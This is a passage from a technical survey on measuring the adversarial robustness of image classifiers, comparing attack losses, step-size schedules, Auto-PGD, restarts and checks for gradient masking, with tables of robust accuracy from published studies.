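Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by an amount u between −2 and 2 (the numbers are made up to resemble their illustration). The runner-up's logit, z_r, is 1 − 1.5u. The true class's logit, z_y, falls from 3.3 to 1.5 as u rises from −0.1 to 0.5, and is constant outside that range. At u = 0, the −z_y term has slope +3 and the z_r term has slope −1.5. Their sum is positive, so the search raises u. It stalls at u = 0.5, where the true class still leads by 1.25. If the search maximized z_r alone, it would reach u = −2, where the runner-up leads by 0.7.

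The Margin Decomposition attack avoids this with a two-stage schedule that PMA later adopted. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it maximizes −z_y alone in odd-numbered runs and z_r alone in even-numbered runs. For the remaining 80 steps, it maximizes the full margin loss.

Ma and colleagues tested it on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. On six of them, it lowered robust accuracy by more than two points compared with the best of four other untargeted attacks. The table shows three of those six, and its last two rows show networks that are more typical. "MD" is Margin Decomposition, and the last two columns are for attacks that target each wrong class in turn.

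| Training method | PGD, CE | PGD, margin | Auto-PGD, DLR | MD | Targeted DLR | Targeted MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 37.53 | 37.54 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 60.61 | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 | 35.94 | 34.87 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20 | 61.50 | 46.36 | 39.39 | 38.55 | 37.03 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 55.07 | 53.66 | 52.74 | 52.53 | 52.51 |
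| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.45 | 63.64 | 60.73 | 60.19 | 60.05 | 60.07 |

Restarts were a poor substitute, since even 100 restarts of 400 steps left the adversarial interpolation network with 70.70% accuracy on a 1,000-image sample. The problem also affects searches that don't use the network's gradients, such as SPSA. There, the two-stage loss raised the success rate on the same network from 24.8% to 40.3%, so the original loss itself must have been directing the search poorly.

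Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing unbalances the gradients. This training technique replaces each label with a softer target that splits some of the probability equally among the wrong classes. It flattens the wrong classes' logits, so their gradients shrink and −z_y dominates. When they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition fell from 44.70% to 44.54%. The apparent improvement of almost six points came entirely from the weakness of the PGD test.

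Antoniou and colleagues question whether imbalance explains Margin Decomposition's success. Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR all combine several logits, so all three should suffer from imbalance, yet switching among them did slightly better than Margin Decomposition. They suggest that the benefit may come from switching itself. This explanation is plausible for ordinary networks but untested on those with severe imbalance, because their 15 CIFAR-10 networks include none of the six on which Margin Decomposition had its largest gains.

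### A term that fades

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, change the loss gradually. Their attack, GAMA, climbs

p_r − p_y + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

where p(x) and p(x′) are the lists of class probabilities for the original and altered images. The first part is the probability margin loss that Xie and colleagues proposed again in 2024. The added term rewards any change in the model's output, whichever class gains. Its weight λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, after which only the margin remains.

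The gradient of the added term weights each class by how far its probability has moved. Suppose the true class's probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60, one wrong class's has risen from 0.05 to 0.30, and another's from 0.05 to 0.10. With λ at 50, the added term gives the three probability gradients weights of −30, +25 and +5, while the margin gives them −1, +1 and 0. The search therefore continues in the direction that has worked so far, as it would with momentum, while still giving some weight to other classes.

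On ten CIFAR-10 networks, one run of GAMA lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.9 points more than one run of Auto-PGD with DLR, and 0.6 points more than FAB, which took about six times as long.

The fading term accounts for little of this. On the TRADES network, Sriramanan and colleagues added the components one at a time, with 100 steps per run:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61 |
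| PGD, logit margin | 54.19 |
| PGD, probability margin | 53.94 |
| With the fading term | 53.73 |
| Full GAMA | 53.29 |

The fading term contributed 0.21 of the 2.32 points. The last 0.44 seems to come from GAMA's starting point, which moves every pixel up or down at random by the full budget. In ten-step attacks, where λ stayed constant, the added term gave no benefit.

### Hidden layers and larger sets of losses

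All these losses use the network's final output. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) adds losses from inside the network. The attacker trains small classifiers to predict the label from hidden-layer outputs, then combines their losses with the usual one when computing the gradient. The rest is ordinary PGD with momentum, a step-size schedule and targeted runs.

In a preliminary experiment, Yu, Gao and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD against a single hidden layer of each of seven published defences. The full networks often misclassified the resulting images, even where attacking the final output had failed. The seven included the neural level sets network, which has enormous logits, and networks trained with adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and sensible adversarial learning, which have imbalanced gradients. Attacking a hidden layer may avoid the misleading gradients of the final layer. Yu,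 Gao and Xu report that their full attack converged faster and matched the best result on a public leaderboard for the TRADES network. But counting only PGD steps understates the computation it needs, since the attacker must first train the extra classifiers.

Another approach is to search for the loss formula automatically. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (2021) adapts AutoLoss-Zero, an earlier method for finding losses that train better models, to look for a loss that brings the measured adversarial risk closer to its true value. The attack then uses the new formula in the same loop as before. The search takes extra computation, and a formula chosen for some networks may do worse on others.

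*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight losses together. It keeps an adjustable number of altered images, so no single image has to score highly on every loss. Each image needs its own gradient at every step, so four images take about as much computation as four ordinary runs. Guo and colleagues also studied which losses worked well together and built a version with only three, and they report that it performed strongly too. Many of the eight may therefore be redundant, just as DLR was redundant in an attack that already used cross-entropy and the margin loss.

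### Do the gains survive at equal cost?

Combining several losses in one search works better than using a single loss, as Antoniou and colleagues' 100-step tests show. The differences among the combined attacks are much smaller. When they gave their three-loss attack the same step-size schedule as GAMA, its robust accuracy was 0.13 points lower than GAMA's on average over the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, and one network accounted for more than half of the total difference. With Margin Decomposition's schedule, its robust accuracy was 0.12 points lower than Margin Decomposition's. SDM, which also combines losses but uses them in stages, came later and isn't included in this comparison.

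The advantage also shrinks against targeted runs. Sriramanan and colleagues compared five restarts of GAMA with a MultiTargeted attack on the five most likely wrong classes. The average accuracy of their ten networks differed by about 0.01 points between the two attacks. In Ma and colleagues' tests with 100 steps per class, targeted Margin Decomposition and targeted DLR were within 0.3 points on 14 of 17 networks. Margin Decomposition was ahead by 0.57 to 1.52 points on the other three, which were trained with bilateral adversarial training, sensible adversarial learning and feature scattering.

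*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes an untargeted attack that gets most of the benefit of targeting by switching losses. It uses cross-entropy in Auto-PGD's initialisation and DLR for all later steps. By their description, the initialisation only computes the gradient that precedes the main loop, so cross-entropy determines little more than the first step. Even so, robust accuracy was 0.18 to 1.10 points lower than with DLR alone on all 12 networks tested.

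Their stronger variant begins with a few steps that maximise the negative of the targeted DLR loss, with the tenth most likely class as the target. These steps push away from that class, but because of the loss's denominator, they also lower the true class's logit and raise those of the third and fourth most likely classes while the prediction is correct. The search therefore starts by bringing the logits of more wrong classes closer to that of the true class.

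On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, this variant left 67.44% accuracy in 275 seconds, compared with 68.23% in 276 seconds for Auto-PGD with DLR. Targeted Auto-PGD left 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Across all 12 networks, the variant left accuracy an average of 0.15 points higher than targeted Auto-PGD did, and the largest gap was 0.70 points.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also combined each untargeted attack with the targeted one, counting an error if either found it. In these combinations, replacing plain DLR with their stronger variant lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points, and on two networks accuracy was slightly higher. Switching losses is therefore most useful to a tester who can do only one or two runs per image. It should add few errors if the tester already targets every plausible class, except on networks with severely imbalanced gradients.

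## How much depends on step size, steps and restarts?

Changing the number of steps can greatly change the robust accuracy PGD measures, even with the same loss. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes PGD attacks on 42 image encoders at a very small ℓ∞ budget, 0.375/255, with five restarts each. Increasing the steps per run from ten to 100 lowered robust accuracy by 27.7 points on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but by only 1.7 points on a ViT-B/16 trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels.

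### Why the step uses only the gradient's sign

A sign step moves every pixel equally far, which suits an ℓ∞ budget because the budget limits each pixel's change separately. A step proportional to the gradient would move a pixel with a gradient entry of 0.001 only a thousandth as far as one with an entry of 1.

The sign step also discards information about which pixels matter most. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a search can use that information. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a tuned step size for each of three update rules. The first was the usual sign step. The second added the raw gradient and clipped the result. The third, their own raw gradient descent (RGD), added the raw gradient to a running change that could grow past the budget. RGD clipped only a copy of that change, which it used to compute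 the next gradient and the final image.

| | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 7 | Pixels at the limit after step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.51 | 46.74 | 43.84 | 43.19 | 86.9% |
| Raw, clipped | 58.74 | 46.70 | 44.98 | 44.54 | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65 | 45.14 | 43.40 | 42.88 | 70.6% |

The step columns give robust accuracy in per cent. Clipped raw steps start well but fall behind, partly because many pixels barely move and partly because clipping discards the gradient's size. If earlier gradients have pushed a pixel to 5ε, clipping resets it to ε, and an opposing step of 2ε then moves it to −ε. With RGD, the same step would lower the hidden value from 5ε to 3ε, and the pixel would stay at ε.

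Across 19 combinations of network and budget, seven RGD steps lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.15 points more than seven sign steps did. The advantage shrinks in longer runs. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with RGD steps, accuracy fell by at most another third of a point. RGD also needs more tuning, because the size of a raw gradient varies between networks. Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 1 to more than 30,000 for the raw-gradient methods, but only from 0.2ε to 2ε for sign steps.

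### Steps that are too small or too large

A sign step moves a pixel by at most the step size α, so N steps move it by at most Nα. If Nα is less than the budget ε, a search that starts at the original image cannot reach the edge of the budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a case on cybersecurity data where ten-step PGD was weaker than a single fast gradient sign step. The budget was 0.30 and the step size was 0.01, so ten steps could cover only a third of the budget. PGD overtook the single step once α reached about 0.05. The paper presents this as specific to normalised tabular data, but the same limit applies to images. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes also kept its image attacks well inside the stated budget.

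*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends a step size of α = ε/N, where N is the number of steps. This is barely enough, because the search reaches the edge of the allowed range only if it starts at the original image and the gradient's sign never changes. After a random start, a pixel may have to move up to 2ε.

A step that is too large can jump over an error. Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by u, between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin loss is 0.01 − |u − 0.033|. The model is wrong only when u is between 0.023 and 0.043. Starting from u = 0, a search with a step size of 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and 0 forever. A step size of 0.025 finds the error on the first step. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* uses this cycling under fixed steps to end runs early without weakening the attack.

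How far a run gets therefore depends on how well its steps agree. If u_i is the change made at step i, then

(distance from start to finish)² = Σ ‖u_i‖² + 2 Σ over i < j of u_i · u_j

A hundred steps of equal length end 100 step lengths from where they started if they all point the same way, 10 if they are all perpendicular to each other, and 0 if each reverses the one before. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses this to explain why PGD makes less progress on networks trained by reinforcement learning than on networks trained with labels. It attributes the difference to gradients that keep turning or reversing. This limits what PGD finds in a fixed number of steps, but not how many errors exist.

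### Adam and decaying step sizes

Adam adjusts the step for each pixel separately. It divides a running average of the pixel's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, the ratio is g/√(g²), which is the sign of the gradient, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. With averaging, a pixel moves a full step if its gradient stays at +2, but hardly moves if the gradient alternates between +2 and −2, because the numerator averages to nearly zero.

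Gowal and colleagues found that Adam was the most consistent optimiser and the least sensitive to step size. Sign steps sometimes did better, for instance on networks with sigmoid activations, which flatten out at large inputs. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) also reports that Adam was consistently stronger, but the two papers share authors, so their findings are not independent. Xie and colleagues later found that Adam weakened their attacks, so it isn't a safe default without tuning.

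Decaying the step size gives the search both large and small steps. Gowal and colleagues usually begin their tuning with Adam, the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, which they divide by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. On CIFAR-10, 0.1 is more than three times the usual budget, so the early steps can throw a pixel from one edge of its range to the other. The last steps, at 0.001, are about a thirtieth of the budget. Another common schedule follows half a cosine wave from 2ε down to zero:

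α_k = ε · (1 + cos(πk/N))

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports that step-size decay helps most when a defence obscures the gradient. But Gowal and colleagues found that the popular combination of cross-entropy loss and fixed sign steps of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over a year.

### Auto-PGD

A schedule fixed in advance shrinks the steps whether or not the search is still making progress. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, decides from the loss itself. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

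1. Set the step size η to 2ε and take one ordinary sign step. This is long enough to carry any pixel to the edge of its range.
2. At each later step, work out the point z that an ordinary sign-and-project step would reach. Then move from x to the projection of x + 0.75 · (z − x) + 0.25 · (x − x_previous).
3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss hasn't improved since then.
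5. After halving η, return to the remembered point and continue from there.

The last term in line 2 is momentum, which dampens reversals. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a pixel has just moved from 0 to 0.1, but its gradient now points back. A plain step of 2ε would send it to −0.1. With momentum it goes to 0.1 − 0.15 + 0.025, or −0.025.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shorten so that the search can explore at first and settle later. If the step size η is halved at every checkpoint, it ends at ε/128.

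The two halving conditions catch different failures. A search that repeatedly raises the loss for three steps and undoes the gain on the fourth is still raising the loss on 75% of its steps, so the first condition never applies. The second condition does apply, because the highest loss found stops improving.

APGD removes the need to choose a step size and schedule for each network. It still contains constants, such as the 0.75, but Croce and Hein keep them the same for every model. The tester chooses only the number of steps, the loss and the number of restarts. The loss also affects which point APGD returns to, because the "best" point in line 3 is the one with the highest surrogate loss. With cross-entropy, APGD can return to a point where the prediction is spread over many classes and abandon one that was closer to an error.

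Croce and Hein compared APGD with momentum PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, using 1,000 test images. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and its loss tended to level off below APGD's at every size. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

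The method can be used with other norms by changing the step. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which uses APGD to generate training examples, describes the ℓ2 step as dividing the gradient by its length and the ℓ1 step as moving only the pixels with the largest gradient entries.

### Longer runs or more restarts?

The compute a test needs is roughly proportional to the number of steps times the number of restarts, so comparisons between attacks need a common limit. *AttackBench* (2024) allows each attack 2,000 queries. There is no known formula for dividing limited compute between steps and restarts. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with one restart, then adding as many restarts as the limit allows.

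Their own figures show that the returns diminish quickly. In the table, "20 × 10" means 20 steps with 10 restarts, and accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Published test | Tuned PGD, same cost | Tuned PGD, far higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62 (100 × 50) | 89.03 (100 × 50) | 88.21 (1,000 × 1,800) |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 45.21 (20 × 10) | 45.18 (20 × 10) | 44.51 (1,000 × 180) |
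| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.53 (1,000 steps) | 54.05 (50 × 20) | 53.70 (1,000 × 180) |

On the TRADES network, tuning the attack and dividing the same 1,000 steps differently among restarts lowered accuracy by 2.48 points. Increasing computation 180-fold lowered it by a further 0.35 points. The 2.48-point drop may not come from restarts alone, because Gowal and colleagues also tuned the loss.

Returns diminish because the easy errors go first. If one run finds the error on an image with probability q, then R independent runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. Take 100 images that all have an error within the budget, with q = 0.5 for 60 of them and q = 0.002 for the other 40. The expected number of errors found is:

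| Restarts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 30 | 61 | 67 | 95 |

The search still misses a third of the errors after 100 restarts, but the result barely changes between 10 and 100, so a tester could easily conclude that it had found everything. Reducing the compute for each run doesn't help much with these images. Raising q does, and a better loss or one run per target class can raise it.

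Longer runs help when the loss is still rising at the last step. On ViT-B/16, ten steps were clearly too few because the search needed more changes of direction. Distance was not the limit, since ten steps of ε/4, the larger of the two step sizes in that experiment, let a pixel travel 2.5ε.

### Letting the search leave the allowed set

A search can also stall because projection keeps cancelling its steps. In 2025, Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, proposed letting it leave the allowed set for a time. Their Constraint Relaxation (CR) attack works as follows:

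1. Run PGD once and rank the wrong classes by their probability at the resulting image.
2. Target the most probable wrong class. Start from the original image and take 150 sign steps, beginning with a step size of ε/2 and halving it every 30 steps.
3. For the first ten steps of each block of 30, clip the image to a budget of ε + α instead of ε, where α is the current step size.
4. At the 21st step of the block, clip it to ε − α, which pulls it back from the edge. At all other steps, use ε.
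5. After every step, clip a copy to the true budget and check the prediction on that copy. Stop if it is wrong.
6. Repeat from line 2 for the next few most probable classes.

With ε at 8/255, the first block therefore searches out to 12/255 and later pulls back to 4/255, but any error it returns is within 8/255. RGD also keeps a change that exceeds the budget, but computes its gradient at the clipped image. CR computes the gradient outside the budget, so it can follow slopes that an ordinary search never reaches.

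Pan and colleagues tested CR on 105 RobustBench networks, with five restarts. After the first restart, they retried only images on which the attack had nearly succeeded. CR found more errors than AutoAttack on 95 networks, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The differences in accuracy are mostly small. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, for example, accuracy was 73.59% under CR and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

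Relaxing the constraint accounts for only part of this. On six leading networks, removing the relaxation and changing nothing else raised measured accuracy by 0.12 to 0.27 points, so the relaxation does find extra errors. Without it, CR lost its lead over AutoAttack but stayed within 0.1 points, which suggests that most of CR's strength comes from targeted runs with a decaying step size. Adding relaxation to the APGD part of AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points on one network and 0.05 on another.

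Pan and colleagues also argue that relaxation helps because it makes the search space far larger. This argument is weak, since most of the added volume may be useless. Their repeated trials are better evidence. On one network, CR found errors on 18 images that AutoAttack had missed, and AutoAttack still failed on ten of them after 100 runs with different random seeds.

### What the path of a run reveals

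If a search gets stuck, its path might show it. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the whole path of PGD on three small convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Each recorded run took 20 steps of ε/4 on cross-entropy from one random start, on 3,000 images that the network initially classified correctly. Robust accuracy came from separate tests with three restarts:

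| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similarly smooth loss curves and average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at 0.2 differed by nearly 60 points. Durgule concludes that the size and smoothness of loss growth do not reliably show which models are more robust.

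The comparison is weaker than it looks because the loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks differ by only 2.28 points, so one would expect similar curves. To test the claim, Durgule would need to compare the curves at 0.2.

Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. PGD followed very different paths on two networks with almost the same robust accuracy at this budget, so the similarity between successive gradients is not a measure of robustness.

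Durgule found that the step at which the prediction first became wrong separated the models best. That is partly true by definition, since the share of images that a model never misclassifies during the 20 steps is a measure of robust accuracy. The evidence also comes from one small architecture and one dataset.

### Which matters more, the loss or the search?

Croce and Hein's experiments on 43 networks are the best comparison because they vary the loss and the search separately. The fixed-step row uses momentum and a step size of ε/4. This combination did best on average among six fixed settings.

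| Average robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing fixed steps with APGD lowers the average by 0.84 to 1.94 points, depending on the loss. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowers it by 4.37 to 5.47 points. Yu and Xu found a similar pattern on what appears to be the TRADES network. Removing momentum and step-size decay weakened the attack by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each loss, while replacing cross-entropy with MIFPE strengthened it by about two points.

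The networks behind these averages differ widely. The next table gives robust accuracies in per cent for six CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Most of the networks are named after the first author of the defence. The PGD columns use cross-entropy without momentum.

| Network | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 | 46.03 |
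| Shafahi | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 | 43.30 | 44.56 |
| Mustafa | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 4.48 | 4.54 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69 | 71.42 | 62.52 | 69.36 | 49.40 |
| Pang, ResNet-32 | 56.02 | 56.04 | 56.22 | 55.91 | 44.56 |
| Pang, ResNet-110 | 85.72 | 85.73 | 85.67 | 85.58 | 0.49 |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, neither the step size nor the loss changes the result by as much as two points. On the Shafahi and Mustafa networks, the step size matters more than the loss. It changes the result on the Mustafa network by more than 12 points, while the two losses give nearly the same result there under APGD. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences distort the loss surface so much that very large steps work better, as a kind of informed random search. The number of restarts can also matter more than the loss, as it does on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network.

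The loss matters more than the step size where cross-entropy misleads the search. On the adversarial interpolation network, large steps find about nine points of the missed errors, while changing the loss finds 20. On the Pang ResNet-110, accuracy stays between 85.58% and 86.23% under all the cross-entropy attacks, with or without momentum, but falls to 0.49% under DLR. A tester who varied only the step size would get nearly identical results and miss this drop.

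## How can a tester tell that the search has failed?

The cross-entropy attacks on the Pang ResNet-110 gave consistent results because they all failed in the same way. A common cause of failed searches is gradient masking, where the network still makes errors but following its gradients doesn't find them.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes gradients useless to an attacker. They describe three causes:

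- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The defence may include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels, or numerical error may corrupt the calculation, as it does in softmax when the logits are very large.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that change the image or the network at random on every run. The gradient from one run may not suit the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as input. This works like an extremely deep network, and the product of so many derivatives can be close to zero or enormous.

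"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose white-box robustness was claimed but not proven. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they left gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient to follow. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the prediction, but replaces the operation that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds both pixels of the toy image to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. BPDA treats the rounding as if it had slope 1. The search then moves to (0.44, 1.00), which rounds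 to (0.45, 1.00) and is still classified as cat. The next step reaches (0.40, 1.00), which is classified as dog.

For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). When a defence's loop makes gradients vanish, the attacker searches over a new variable that generates only images the loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

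### What a better loss can repair

By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD follows is

gradient of loss = Σ_i (∂loss/∂z_i) · ∇z_i

The loss determines only the weights, ∂loss/∂z_i. The logit gradients, ∇z_i, depend on the network. A better loss can therefore help when softmax has rounded the weights to zero, or when the weights are largest for classes the search can't reach. It can't supply a useful direction if the logit gradients are zero, random or wrong.

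In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) retested several defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of them on 100 images, in per cent.

| Defence | Cause of failure | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Numerical error in softmax | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
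| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Randomness | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| JPEG compression | No useful derivative | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |

DLR fully repairs the test of defensive distillation because it bypasses softmax. On the next two defences it does little or no better than cross-entropy, and the tester has to average over random draws. APGD couldn't run on the JPEG defence, so Pintor and colleagues attacked the network without compression and transferred the images, but DLR did worse than cross-entropy there. Using BPDA for the compression step and for another layer that distorts the gradients fixed the attack.

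### Adversarial logit pairing

A search can also fail on a network that has gradients everywhere. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed a defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) that trains a network to give similar logits to an image and to an adversarial version of it. The training loss is

cross-entropy on the original image + λ · distance between the two sets of logits

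They claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported 0.6% accuracy. They first used the defence's own evaluation code and found that increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. This attack made the model predict a randomly chosen target class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

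Plots of the loss around test images suggested that the search needed more steps because logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier and lower near the original image, without removing the errors.

The two accuracy figures may come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that they had produced the 27.9% with unreleased models, whereas the retest used the released ones. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, give a cleaner comparison. They attacked a single released network, fine-tuned on a smaller dataset called Tiny ImageNet, at the same budget of 16/255:

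| Steps | Step size | Runs per image | Accuracy under targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/255 | 1 | 31.8% |
| 400 | 4/255 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 400 | 4/255 | 100 | 3.6% |

Logit pairing provided some robustness. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, a network trained with it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks and 0% for an ordinary network.

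### Checks on the search

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masked gradients. They involve comparisons where the tester knows what a working search should find.

An attack with an unlimited budget should reduce the model's accuracy to zero. The allowed set then includes images of every class, so an error must exist, and a search that doesn't find one has failed. A larger budget should also increase the attack's success, because the larger set contains the smaller one.

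**Adding steps and restarts should eventually stop changing the result.** If the search keeps every error it finds, measured accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the search continues. If accuracy is still falling, the search hasn't finished. Accuracy on the released logit pairing model was still falling between 20 and 100 steps. A stable result is weaker evidence that the search has succeeded, as the Pang network shows.

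**Iterated attacks should beat one-step attacks.** An iterated attack can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck, or its steps are too short to use the whole perturbation budget.

**Attacks without gradients should not beat attacks with them.** A white-box attacker can use gradients as well as do everything a black-box attacker can. If the black-box attack does better, the search is probably following misleading gradients. Random sampling of 100,000 or more points also shouldn't find errors that PGD misses.

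An attack can pass a check and still overstate robustness. Mosbach and colleagues trained an MNIST network with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Accuracy was 70.6% under default PGD but 54.1% under the gradient-free SPSA attack, a clear warning because an attack that uses gradients should find more errors than one that doesn't. PGD with more and larger steps lowered accuracy to 39.0%, which passed this check. But 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%, so the 39.0% figure was at least 34 points too high.

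### The first-order stationarity measure

A tester can also ask whether an individual run has finished climbing. The size of the gradient is a poor guide because the highest loss often lies at the edge of the budget, where the gradient is still large but points out of the allowed set. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a measure that takes the budget into account, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC):

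FOSC(x′) = max over v in S(x) of (v − x′) · g

Here x′ is the current image and g is the gradient of the loss there. FOSC estimates how much the loss could still rise within the allowed set if the gradient stayed constant. It is never negative, because v can be x′ itself. For an ℓ∞ budget, ignoring the limits on pixel values, it equals

ε · Σ_i |g_i| − (x′ − x) · g

The toy search shows the difference between FOSC and the size of the gradient:

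| Point | Gradient of cross-entropy | FOSC | Actual rise still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.95) | (−1.76, 0.82) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| (0.44, 1.00) | (−2.07, 0.97) | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| (0.40, 1.00) | (−2.21, 1.04) | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is largest at the last point, although the search has finished. FOSC correctly falls to zero.

A high FOSC value means that the search has stopped too early or keeps reversing direction. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) shows this for an input with one pixel. If the steps add up to more than the budget and all go the same way, the search reaches the edge of the budget and FOSC is zero. A positive value therefore means that some steps went in opposite directions.

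A value of zero is harder to interpret. FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so if a network's gradient has underflowed, the search appears to have converged perfectly. A search can also converge to the wrong point. In Robey and colleagues' two-coordinate example, FOSC is zero at the point of highest cross-entropy, but the model classifies that point correctly. Under the margin loss, FOSC also grows with the scale of the logits, so a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another.

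### Six indicators and their repairs

Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six automatic indicators, each with a suggested repair:

| Failure | What the indicator detects | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
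| Discarded success | An earlier image on the path was an error, but the final one is not | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| Attack on a stand-in | The image fools a simplified model but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

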